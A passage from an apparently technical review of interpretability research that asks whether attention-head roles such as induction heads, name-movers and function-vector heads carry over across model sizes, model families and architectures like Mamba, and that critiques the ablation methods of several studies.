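The first ratio measures the share of the heads' direct effect on the two names' logits that comes from name-movers and copy-suppression heads. The second measures the share of the effect on the name-movers that comes from S-inhibition heads, and the third measures the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads. If a model switched to a different method, heads without these labels should account for more of the effect, and at least one ratio should fall.

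None of the ratios shifted dramatically once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step, in the five model sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia 70M never learned the task.

This is good evidence that the same kinds of heads produce most of the effect at all five sizes, but the test is somewhat loose. If the ratio is just above 50%, heads with no known role account for almost half of the effect, and those heads could do different things in different models. The third step is also lenient, because a head qualifies if its induction or duplicate-token score is above average. In a model where most heads score close to zero, even a low score can qualify, although the researchers also inspected the attention patterns by hand.

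The circuits aren't identical either. The larger models use duplicate-token heads for IOI, but Pythia 160M doesn't. Copy-suppression heads help on this task in Pythia because they push down the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small they push down the correct name. The heads do the same thing in both cases, but a label such as "negative name-mover", which describes their effect on the answer, would fit only GPT-2 small.

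### How many heads share a role

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for IOI and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. They conclude that as models grow, more heads take on the same roles, and the heads don't necessarily become more specialised. But with at most six models per task, only the correlation of 0.9 would be statistically significant by the usual standard.

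*Spectral Probe-Circuits* seems to show the opposite. It concludes that the induction circuit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of heads, because it counts 11 heads in the circuit in Pythia 410M and 3 in Pythia 1B. But Pythia 1B has fewer heads in total, 128 compared with 384, because its heads are much wider. The circuit takes up 2.9% of the heads in Pythia 410M and 2.3% in Pythia 1B, which is compatible with a constant share. Parameter count is a poor measure of size here, and plotting circuit size against the number of heads would test both claims better.

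Circuits at different checkpoints also had more components in common in the larger models. Some of the differences between checkpoints in the small models may come from the search, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits vary between samples of prompts even when the model doesn't change. In that study, though, circuits varied more in the larger models. The two studies used different search methods, and one compared components while the other compared connections, so the trends don't necessarily conflict.

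### A formula for when induction heads form

The similar timing across Pythia sizes could be a peculiarity of how its developers trained it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tests this by varying the training settings. For each model, the researchers tracked the highest induction score of any head and fitted three straight lines to the curve, one for the initial flat stretch, one for the rise and one for the plateau. They took the first bend as the point where induction heads start to form. The number of training steps $U$ before that point is roughly

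$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23% fewer steps, but the model has then read 55% more tokens. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 400 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is earlier than the 2 billion tokens in the study by Tigges and colleagues, probably because the formula predicts the start of the rise.

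Model size doesn't appear in the formula because it made no detectable difference ($p=0.966$). Within the confidence interval, a model ten times as large could still need anywhere from 26% fewer steps to 33% more.

The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This correlation overstates how well the formula works, because the number of tokens is the number of steps times $B$ times $C$. Both the prediction and the observation therefore contain the factor $BC$, which varies from about 500 to 2 million. A fairer test is to predict the number of steps for models left out of the fit. The formula explained 77 to 93% of the variation in that test, which is still very good for two variables.

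The evidence is thinner for large models. The researchers trained 29 of the models themselves, none with more than 350 million parameters. The other six are Pythia models, which all have the same batch size and sequence length, so neither setting varies among the models above 350 million parameters. The formula also predicts only when the score begins to rise, not how many induction heads a model will have or how much it will rely on them.

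### Induction heads matter less for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that models' reliance on induction heads and function-vector heads changes with size. They studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores on repeated random tokens and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. To get a head's function-vector score, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average on correct examples of the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

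Induction heads and function-vector heads had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores are related. A typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranks just as high on function-vector score.

Because of this relation, removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, but when they removed induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

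In Pythia 70M, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The difference between the two effects grew with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads.

Some of that growth may come from differences in starting accuracy. Pythia 70M gets only about a tenth of the answers right and Pythia 6.9B about half, so the larger model's accuracy can fall much further. The exclusion rule also exempts only one of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M from removal, compared with about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B. At every size, the comparison also favors function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on tasks of this kind, while the induction score measures only attention. Yin and Steinhardt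 used different tasks for scoring and testing, which removes part of that advantage. None of this explains why removing high-scoring induction heads from a large model does no more damage than removing random ones, and I trust that result more than the size of the gap.

The result also depends on the measure. Olsson and colleagues had linked induction heads to how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Large models therefore still use their induction heads, but apparently not much for learning a task from examples.

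A single head can also matter less in a larger model because the model has more heads. Rivière and Trott tested how Pythia models interpret ambiguous words and found that removing one head did about 30 times as much damage in a 14-million-parameter model as in Pythia 410M. They suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function. But Pythia 410M has 16 times as many heads, so one head is a much smaller share of the total. Removing the same share of heads from each model would show how much of the difference comes from overlap.

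### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores first, but no head changed in the opposite direction. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, head 17 in layer 8 looked like an induction head early on, but its induction score fell as its function-vector score rose.

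Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may help these heads develop a more useful role, after which they stop performing it. Or the heads may still perform induction alongside a second role, which divides their attention and lowers their induction score. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still does a lot of damage. That argument is weak, because most function-vector heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so many of the removed heads could still have had both roles. The first explanation also doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

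Under either explanation, a classifier's label of "induction" for a head at step 4,000 can be correct for that checkpoint but misleading about the finished model.

### Labels in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early test of whether circuit analysis works in a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), they studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 5,120 heads, answers multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use smaller versions as a comparison because the 1B and 7B models performed at chance when the answer had to be a letter, scoring 25% and 26%. The 70B model scored 68%.

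The standard methods ran without much trouble. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct answer's letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 components from one prompt into another made the model give the other prompt's answer most of the time. Single components were harder to interpret. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

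They sorted the heads by attention pattern into four groups without sharp boundaries. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copies it. Before that, other heads, called content gatherers, bring information about the right answer to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues used the same name for heads that do a similar job in GPT-2 Medium.

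Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the correct-letter heads look for. For ordinary questions, they could reduce each head's queries and keys to three directions without hurting its performance. They guessed that these directions encode "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts:

- Changing the punctuation between answers, or removing the introduction, made no significant difference.
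- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task poorly and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute. They paid almost no attention to the numbers.

The label "correct letter" therefore describes these heads well on standard questions, but only partly on questions with changes most people would consider trivial. This doesn't show that labels get worse as models get larger, because labels in small models have similar limits.

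Later studies include models of this size or larger but test other things. Elhelo and Geva labelled heads from their weights, Pinier and colleagues used attention templates, and Maiorca and colleagues compared the attention that tokens receive rather than the roles of heads.

### Which answers stay the same as models grow

The same roles exist across model sizes, provided the models are large enough to do the task. This is the clearest positive answer among the five questions about transfer. The main IOI roles recur in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same three roles for logical reasoning in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

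Some roles are easier than others to find with the same score across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues used scores from earlier work to find induction heads and name-movers in the five Pythia sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and path patching supported the labels. They didn't look for these heads in the 6.9B and 12B models, which also learned IOI, because finding circuits in them would have taken too much computing power. The function-vector score is less dependable. Yin and Steinhardt combined the outputs of the top 2% of heads by this score into a function vector and added it to prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, including some smaller and some larger than Pythia 2.8B, but not in Pythia 2.8B itself.

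The same threshold should work reasonably well for induction heads, because their highest scores rise only slightly with size. It would not work for function-vector heads, whose highest scores follow no clear trend with size and are markedly higher in Pythia 1B and 1.4B than in the other models. Yin and Steinhardt suspect this is because those two models have unusually wide heads for their size.

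The locations of attention-head roles roughly carry over to larger models. Induction heads are generally in the early to middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper, which narrows the search in a new model but doesn't identify the exact layer.

Removing induction heads hurts learning from examples in small models but not in large ones, even though the heads have similar scores in both. A classifier that uses attention alone would give both sets of heads the same label despite this difference.

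## Do roles carry over between model families?

Model families usually differ in training data and tokenizer, and somewhat in architecture. Any of these differences can cause a role classifier to fail on a new family. A classifier can also appear to fail because the researcher chose an unsuitable measure or compared ablations of different sizes, and both problems affect the main studies in this area.

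### Four tasks in three models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu ran the same attention screens and ablations on three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMo and OLMoE have similar designs and training data, but OLMoE is a mixture of experts. The four tasks were IOI, completing a range of years with a later year, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu used only words that are single tokens in all three tokenizers, which removes one common reason for a score to fail in a new family.

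For IOI, Xu used four screens named after roles in GPT-2 small. The previous-token and induction screens came from Xu's earlier recipe. The other two measure attention from the final "to" in "John gave a drink to". A head scores highly as a name-mover if it attends more to "Mary" than to either occurrence of "John". It counts as an S-inhibition head if it puts at least 10% of its attention on "John" and attends at least twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". For each of these two screens, Xu replaced the top five heads' outputs with averages.

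The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. An answer is correct if the right name is the model's top prediction. The random figures are averages over ten draws from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
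| Random, for comparison with name-mover | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random, for comparison with S-inhibition | −4.4 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

A different screen does the most damage in each model. Xu concludes that the method transfers between model families but the circuits it finds do not.

The size of some contrasts depends on the controls. Xu first compared OLMo's S-inhibition heads with a single random draw of heads, which raised accuracy by 5 points, and called the contrast "essentially infinite". With ten draws, the S-inhibition heads did 4.8 times as much damage as random ones, which is a real effect but not an exceptional one.

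The largest effect in the table, the 82-point loss in Pythia, has no ten-draw control. This matters because random ablations can have very different effects in the same model, ranging on the series task from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. Removing Pythia's previous-token heads left accuracy unchanged on the task with years, which is some evidence that their removal doesn't simply break the model. But that task is scored leniently, since any later two-digit year counts as correct.

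### Name-movers that don't seem to matter

Removing Pythia's five name-mover-like heads raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing random heads raised it by 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The difference is too small to show that the name-mover-like heads lower accuracy. The screen also doesn't distinguish name-movers from negative name-movers, which attend to the same name but lower its logit. If the five heads included some of each, their effects could cancel out.

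Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence that Pythia does have name-movers. In their path-patching tests, which included Pythia 1B, name-movers and copy-suppression heads produced most of the attention heads' direct effect on the two names. Backup heads can't take over during path patching.

Backup heads are a serious problem for Xu's test because they can take over when the heads being tested are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-movers from GPT-2 small, the logit gap shrank by only 5%. By Xu's criteria, the original name-movers would hardly count as a cause of indirect object identification (IOI), even in the model where researchers discovered them.

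Xu's own results suggest something similar in Pythia. Removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone. The model's average logit gap went from 4.00 in favour of the right name to 0.47 in favour of the wrong one. The ten-draw controls don't cover this combination, but the name-mover-like heads seem to help the model choose the right name once the S-inhibition heads are gone. Xu suggests that the answer is already present before layer 9, where strong attention to the right name begins. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy, because nine of the ten removed heads are in layer 9 or later.

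The S-inhibition label is also uncertain. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads change the name-movers' queries, but Xu's screen checks only where a head attends. Xu describes OLMo's heads as lowering the logit of the repeated name, which sounds closer to copy suppression. The ablation shows that OLMo depends on some heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the repeated name.

Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE barely changed accuracy but reduced the logit gap from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMoE gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its accuracy is only 58.6% because its top prediction often isn't a name. Accuracy therefore mostly measures whether OLMoE produces a name. On that reading, name-movers and S-inhibition heads could have the same roles as in GPT-2 small, where name-movers promote names and S-inhibition heads help select which one.

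OLMo shows the same problem on the year task. Removing the five heads that attend most selectively to the starting year lowered accuracy by 0.6 points but reduced the logit gap, which was about 5, by 1.98.

### The wrong GPT-2

Xu could have checked the screens on GPT-2 small, where the heads with each role are already known, but reports that GPT-2 doesn't solve IOI at 124 million parameters. Xu measured 13% accuracy and found that the model preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts. However, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at 79.7%.

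The likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a paper in the same series, lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a nanoGPT model trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, so it has the same architecture as OpenAI's model but different weights. The composed-task paper doesn't specify which of the two models Xu tested, but its results fit the nanoGPT model far better.

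This undermines Xu's claim that IOI becomes reliably solvable only at around 1 billion parameters. It also leaves the study without a positive control. Running the four screens on OpenAI's model would show how many of the 26 known heads the screens find, and whether ablation ranks the roles as expected.

### Five possible outcomes

Xu sorts the results into five categories:

- **Primary cause:** removing the heads does more damage than any other screen for that model and task, and at least three times as much as removing random heads.
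- **Secondary cause:** removing them does substantial damage, but another screen does more.
- **Correlate:** the heads have the expected attention pattern, but removing them does little harm.
- **Interferer:** removing them improves performance.
- **Null:** removing them has about the same effect as removing random heads.

These categories are more informative than "circuit found" or "no circuit found", but their boundaries are loose. Correlates and nulls both have the right attention pattern and no clear effect. Xu lists OLMo's name-movers as a secondary cause, although that category normally requires three times as much damage as random heads cause, and they caused only 1.8 times as much.

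Only five heads, all in Pythia, clearly interfere with recall of cities. Removing any one of them raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Four were mainly attention sinks, so Xu excluded sinks and took the top five of the remaining heads, which included the fifth original head. Removing this new set lowered accuracy by 16 points, which suggests that the corrected selection found heads the model uses.

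The same correction, which had improved the classifier in another family, discarded useful heads in OLMo. All five of OLMo's original heads were sinks, but removing three of them individually lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points. After Xu excluded sinks, removing the five replacement heads had almost no effect. Xu recommends removing each head individually. This test would have revealed the problem here, but it can miss heads that have backups.

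### Do mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads?

In OLMoE, ablating the heads selected by the previous-token screen did the most damage on every task except IOI. Xu proposes that other abilities in mixture-of-experts models build on previous-token heads. Each token in OLMoE passes through only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, and Xu suggests that such a model needs a stable way to carry information between positions.

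The table compares each task's own screen with the previous-token screen, again in percentage points.

| Task and heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, task screen | −68.6 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| Later year, previous-token | 0 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Next in series, task screen | −38.1 | −80.5 | −1.7 |
| Next in series, previous-token | −28.0 | – | −57.6 |
| City, task screen | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
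| City, previous-token | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |

The evidence from the years task is very weak. In OLMoE, the two screens differ by 1.4 points, or seven prompts out of 500, and the previous-token set contains eight heads while the task's own set contains five. The order reverses on the logit gap, where removing the task's own heads caused a drop of 2.33 and removing the previous-token heads caused a drop of 2.21.

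Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy on city recall by about 41% of its original value in both OLMo, which has no experts, and OLMoE, which does. This is an exception to Xu's claim that no two combinations of task and model share a primary screen with a similar effect. It may be the study's best evidence of transfer, since the two models were trained on similar data and depend on the same kind of head to about the same degree.

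The remaining case is the series task, where OLMoE's drop of 57.6 points is large. Overall, previous-token heads come first in five of the twelve combinations, and three of those five are in OLMoE. If the five were distributed at random, at least three would fall among OLMoE's four combinations about 15% of the time.

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) supports part of Xu's explanation. Suppressing one attention head in a Qwen mixture-of-experts model reduced the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54%. Removing a head can therefore do damage by changing which experts process a token. But removing many kinds of heads could have this effect, so it doesn't explain why previous-token heads would be special.

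Xu presents the idea as a hypothesis and suggests testing it on Mixtral and DBRX. It would be more informative to train matched models with and without experts, several times each with different random seeds. With only one model of each kind, a difference between them could come from either the architecture or the seed.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate roles?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) attributes a larger difference between families to how heads share keys and values. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ranked the heads in each model and removed them in that order until performance fell by 80%.

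| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations to break IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablations to break induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ablations to break recall of facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IOI logit gap before ablation | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

The third row covers only facts that all three models in a family can recall. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, which would make many modern models easier to interpret than older ones of the same size.

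However, one ablation probably removes more in Qwen than in Pythia. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two key-value heads, so six query heads share each key-value head. In the other two Qwen models, seven query heads share each one. Venkatesh describes the ablation as zeroing values and notes that removing a key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it.

The results also suggest that Venkatesh removed whole groups of heads. The top heads for recalling facts are number 7 in the 0.5B model, number 6 in the 1.5B model and number 0 in the 7B model, each the first in its group. We would expect this if all the heads in a group had the same score and the ranking listed the first one. If the heads had separate scores and the top head were equally likely to be anywhere in its group, the chance of all three being first would be about 1 in 300.

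If ablating a key-value head in Qwen disables every query head that shares it, breaking indirect object identification (IOI) takes six or seven query heads in Qwen and two to five in Pythia. One key-value head is 1.8% of those in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while two heads are 0.5% of those in Pythia 1.4B. For induction, six ablations in the larger Qwen models could affect from 6 to 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. The apparent concentration in Qwen could therefore come largely from counting key-value heads instead of query heads.

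Ablating a whole group can also hide what its individual heads do. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found two pairs of previous-token heads in Gemma-2 9B with opposing effects, and the heads in each pair belonged to the same group. Ablating the group would measure only their net effect.

Small starting logit gaps also weaken the IOI results. The gap is 0.41 in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 4.00 for Pythia 1B in Xu's study. An ablation can easily remove 80% of such a small gap without removing the main part of a circuit. Venkatesh also scored heads on only 20 sentences per model.

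### Does a first-layer head have a role in IOI?

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for IOI is in layer 0, the first layer. Removing it from the 1.5B model reduced the logit gap from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. A first-layer head's only input is the tokens and their positions, and every later layer receives its output. The head could help the model detect that "John" occurs twice, or it could do something that nearly every task requires.

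The factual recall results make it more likely that ablating layer 0 causes general damage. Layer 0 is again the critical layer in both models, and ablating it reduced accuracy to 1.7% in the 1.5B model and 4.8% in the 7B model. IOI and recalling capital cities require quite different computations, so an ablation that destroys performance on both tasks probably damages something they share.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that removing a head doesn't always break the model. But a middle-layer head feeds fewer later components and receives a different kind of input, so the control doesn't show that the first-layer head is specific to IOI. A better control would remove other first-layer heads and also measure how well the model predicts ordinary text.

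*Spectral Probe-Circuits* shows why both checks matter. One copy of its 51-million-parameter model relies on four first-layer heads to retrieve a codeword. Removing those four heads raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing all 16 first-layer heads hurt retrieval only slightly more but raised the loss to 3.96. The four heads were therefore much more specific to retrieval than the layer as a whole.

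In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke removed five heads, including head 0 in layer 0, which Venkatesh ranks first for recalling facts. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.88 on calculations with times and by at most 0.49 on any other family of prompts, including factual questions. The drop on factual questions was far smaller than the near-total loss of factual recall in Venkatesh's study. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast is also consistent with Venkatesh having removed a whole group of heads while Quirke removed individual ones.

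Even this more selective effect didn't justify a narrow role, because the same head failed Quirke's test of moving its output to another prompt.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) measures specificity more directly. It selects heads by what they write and removes them. The specificity score is the relative loss on retrieval minus the relative loss on questions the model can answer from memory. A score of 1 means that removing the heads destroys retrieval and leaves memory intact. Across six models from three families, removing the selected heads severely damaged retrieval and left factual recall close to its starting level. The same calculation with two unrelated tasks would help show whether Qwen's first-layer heads have a role in IOI.

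### Training differences

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. For factual recall, Pythia was prompted to complete sentences and Qwen to answer questions. Venkatesh calls grouped-query attention the simplest explanation for the results, but the study can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

Large differences can also arise between models that use the same type of attention, such as Llama-2-7B and Pythia, which both use multi-head attention. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) looked for heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy the meaning of a word, as in translation. Removing the token-copying heads left Llama-2-7B's ability to give synonyms intact, but in Pythia it also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The paper suggests that the two roles may be partly fused in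 Pythia because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Shorter training could also explain why Pythia's circuits look more spread out than Qwen's.

Sharing keys and values might still affect where roles form. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model with multi-head latent attention, in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed vector. All five of its induction heads were in the same layer. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes this arrangement more efficient, but five heads in one model are weak evidence, especially since where roles form also varies between retrained copies.

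Separate families can also be less independent than they look. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports that heads for retrieving information from images occupy the same middle layers in InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which come from different organisations. All four models have 36 blocks, and InternVL3.5 models of this shape build on Qwen3 language models. The two families may therefore have inherited this position from a common ancestor rather than learned it independently.

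### Retrieval heads in three models

*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (Anand, Ilanyan et al., ICML 2026) shows how transfer can succeed within a model and still be unclear between models. The study tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involve extracting facts from US companies' annual reports.

Anand and colleagues looked for query-focused retrieval heads, which *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* identifies by how their attention responds to a question. For each task and model, they ranked the heads, removed the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

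Within a model, removing heads selected on one task usually damaged performance on the other tasks too. After correcting for the number of heads removed, the damage caused by each task's heads in one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in another. How easily each task was damaged was somewhat more consistent between models, with 18 to 59% of the variation explained.

There is good evidence that each model has a pool of retrieval heads shared across tasks, but *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found more specialisation. Heads' retrieval scores on question-answering tasks had relatively low similarity to their scores on a citation-finding task, so the pool may not cover every kind of retrieval.

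The low correlation between models is harder to interpret. If all eight tasks select nearly the same heads, the damage will also be nearly the same for each task, and the small differences between tasks may be mostly noise. Two models could then have equivalent retrieval heads and still show almost no correlation. Still, the result means we can't use one model to predict which task will yield the most damaging heads in another.

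Anand and colleagues also restored the heads' original outputs after ablation. This recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while restoring random heads or others from the same layers did not. Retrieval heads therefore carry information that all three models need for the answer. But Quirke's experiments demonstrate that restoring a head's own output on a prompt shows only that the head matters on that prompt. Comparing roles directly would require testing whether the heads read and write the same kinds of information in each model.

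### Absent, or less important?

An ablation test can fail because a role is absent, or because the model has heads with that role but doesn't depend on the ones removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Wang, 2026) gives a clear example of the second case. Wang scored every head in six models for induction on repeated random tokens, removed the five highest-scoring heads from each model, and measured how much of the model's benefit from the repetition disappeared.

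| Model | Total heads | Benefit lost without the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 144 | 63.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 60.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% |

Differences in the number of heads can't explain the whole pattern. Pythia 2.8B has more heads than GPT-2 Large, so five heads are a smaller share of the model, yet it loses over ten times as much of the benefit.

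GPT-2 Medium mainly uses attention heads other than these five for induction. Wang grouped heads whose weights were strongly linked and found that all five belonged to a group of 47. Removing the whole group eliminated 93.4% of the benefit, compared with 2.0% for random sets of the same size. Removing only the other 42 still eliminated 75.4%. A researcher who tested only the top five could wrongly conclude that GPT-2 Medium has no working induction heads.

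The choice of test can create the same false impression. Pythia 160M did worse than chance on sequences where the pair to be copied had occurred only once, so Venkatesh reports that it has no functional induction heads. But when Wang tested the same model on a repeated block of 128 tokens, it depended heavily on its top five induction heads. Its heads can do induction, but a single earlier occurrence doesn't seem to be enough for the model to rely on them.

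Removing the same share of heads also affects some model families more than others. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing the 3% of heads most associated with recognising a sentiment task reduced accuracy on three other sets of questions to near zero in Llama models. The effect was similar but weaker in two Qwen models. However, Qwen2.5 does depend on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models to chance on patterned sequences, while removing as many other heads had little effect.

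To show that a role is absent, researchers would need a score that works whether or not the model depends on the head, such as one based on the head's weights. They would also need to check for backup heads and for versions of the role spread over several heads. A small effect from ablating a few heads is not enough evidence. The retrained GPT-2 in Xu's study would be a good place to start, because it has the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but barely distinguishes the correct name from the incorrect one. It might lack name-movers, or it might have them but lack the heads that direct them to the correct name.

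## Roles in models without attention heads and in models of other data

Some language models have no attention heads, so a label like "induction head" can't literally apply to them, but they may still do what the label describes. Any model that predicts B after A B ... A has to store the pair and find it again. Most research on this question concerns Mamba, a state-space model.

### How Mamba carries information forward

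A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, and each head can look back at all of them. A state-space model keeps only a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

$$s_t=A_t\,s_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after token $t$, and $x_t$ is the input at that token. The layer's output is $C_t\,s_t$, if we leave out a direct term for the current token. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the new token is added to it, and $C_t$ what is read out. In Mamba all three depend on the input, so some tokens change the state a lot and others hardly at all. Once a token is in the state, the layer can't access it separately.

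Before this update, each layer applies a short convolution that mixes each token's vector with those of the previous three tokens. Mamba therefore uses the convolution to move information over short distances and the state to move it over long distances.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Mamba has no obvious counterpart to a head or an MLP neuron, so Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universality*, 2024) compared features instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of Pythia 160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba, which have the same tokenizer and training data. Then they ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly.

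The best matches between Pythia's and Mamba's features had an average correlation of 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from another seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Individual neurons had almost no close matches. RWKV, another recurrent model, had slightly lower correlations with Pythia than Mamba did.

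Changing the architecture therefore seems to matter little more than changing the seed. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, though, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match. The near-zero result for neurons also doesn't show how often autoencoder features would match by chance. Running the autoencoders on an untrained Mamba would give a better baseline.

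That baseline matters because the closest matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and any two models with the same tokenizer have to represent the current token. Most of the more complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A match also shows only that both models represent the same information, not which component wrote it.

### Induction without an induction head

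To find the components, Wang, Ge and colleagues used path patching on random sequences of the form A B ... A. They worked backwards from the prediction of B:

1. They replaced the state of each layer, just before the second A, with its value from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. In layer 17 this lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. No other layer lowered it by more than about 2.
2. They replaced the input to layer 17's state at one position at a time. Only the position after B mattered. Replacing the input at B itself had no effect.
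3. They replaced the vectors that enter layer 17's convolution. Changing either A's vector or B's vector lowered the logit by 8 to 15.

In the sequence A B C ... A, the convolution at C combines information about A and B, and the layer writes the pair into its state. When A appears again, the layer reads B from that state.

In Mamba, the convolution does the job of a transformer's previous-token head and the state does the job of its induction head, but both are in the same layer. Mamba also stores the pair AB one token late, at the token after B, even though the convolution already has both A and B available at B. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this "off by one" and don't know why it happens. They also saw it in the IOI task, where each name enters the state at the following token.

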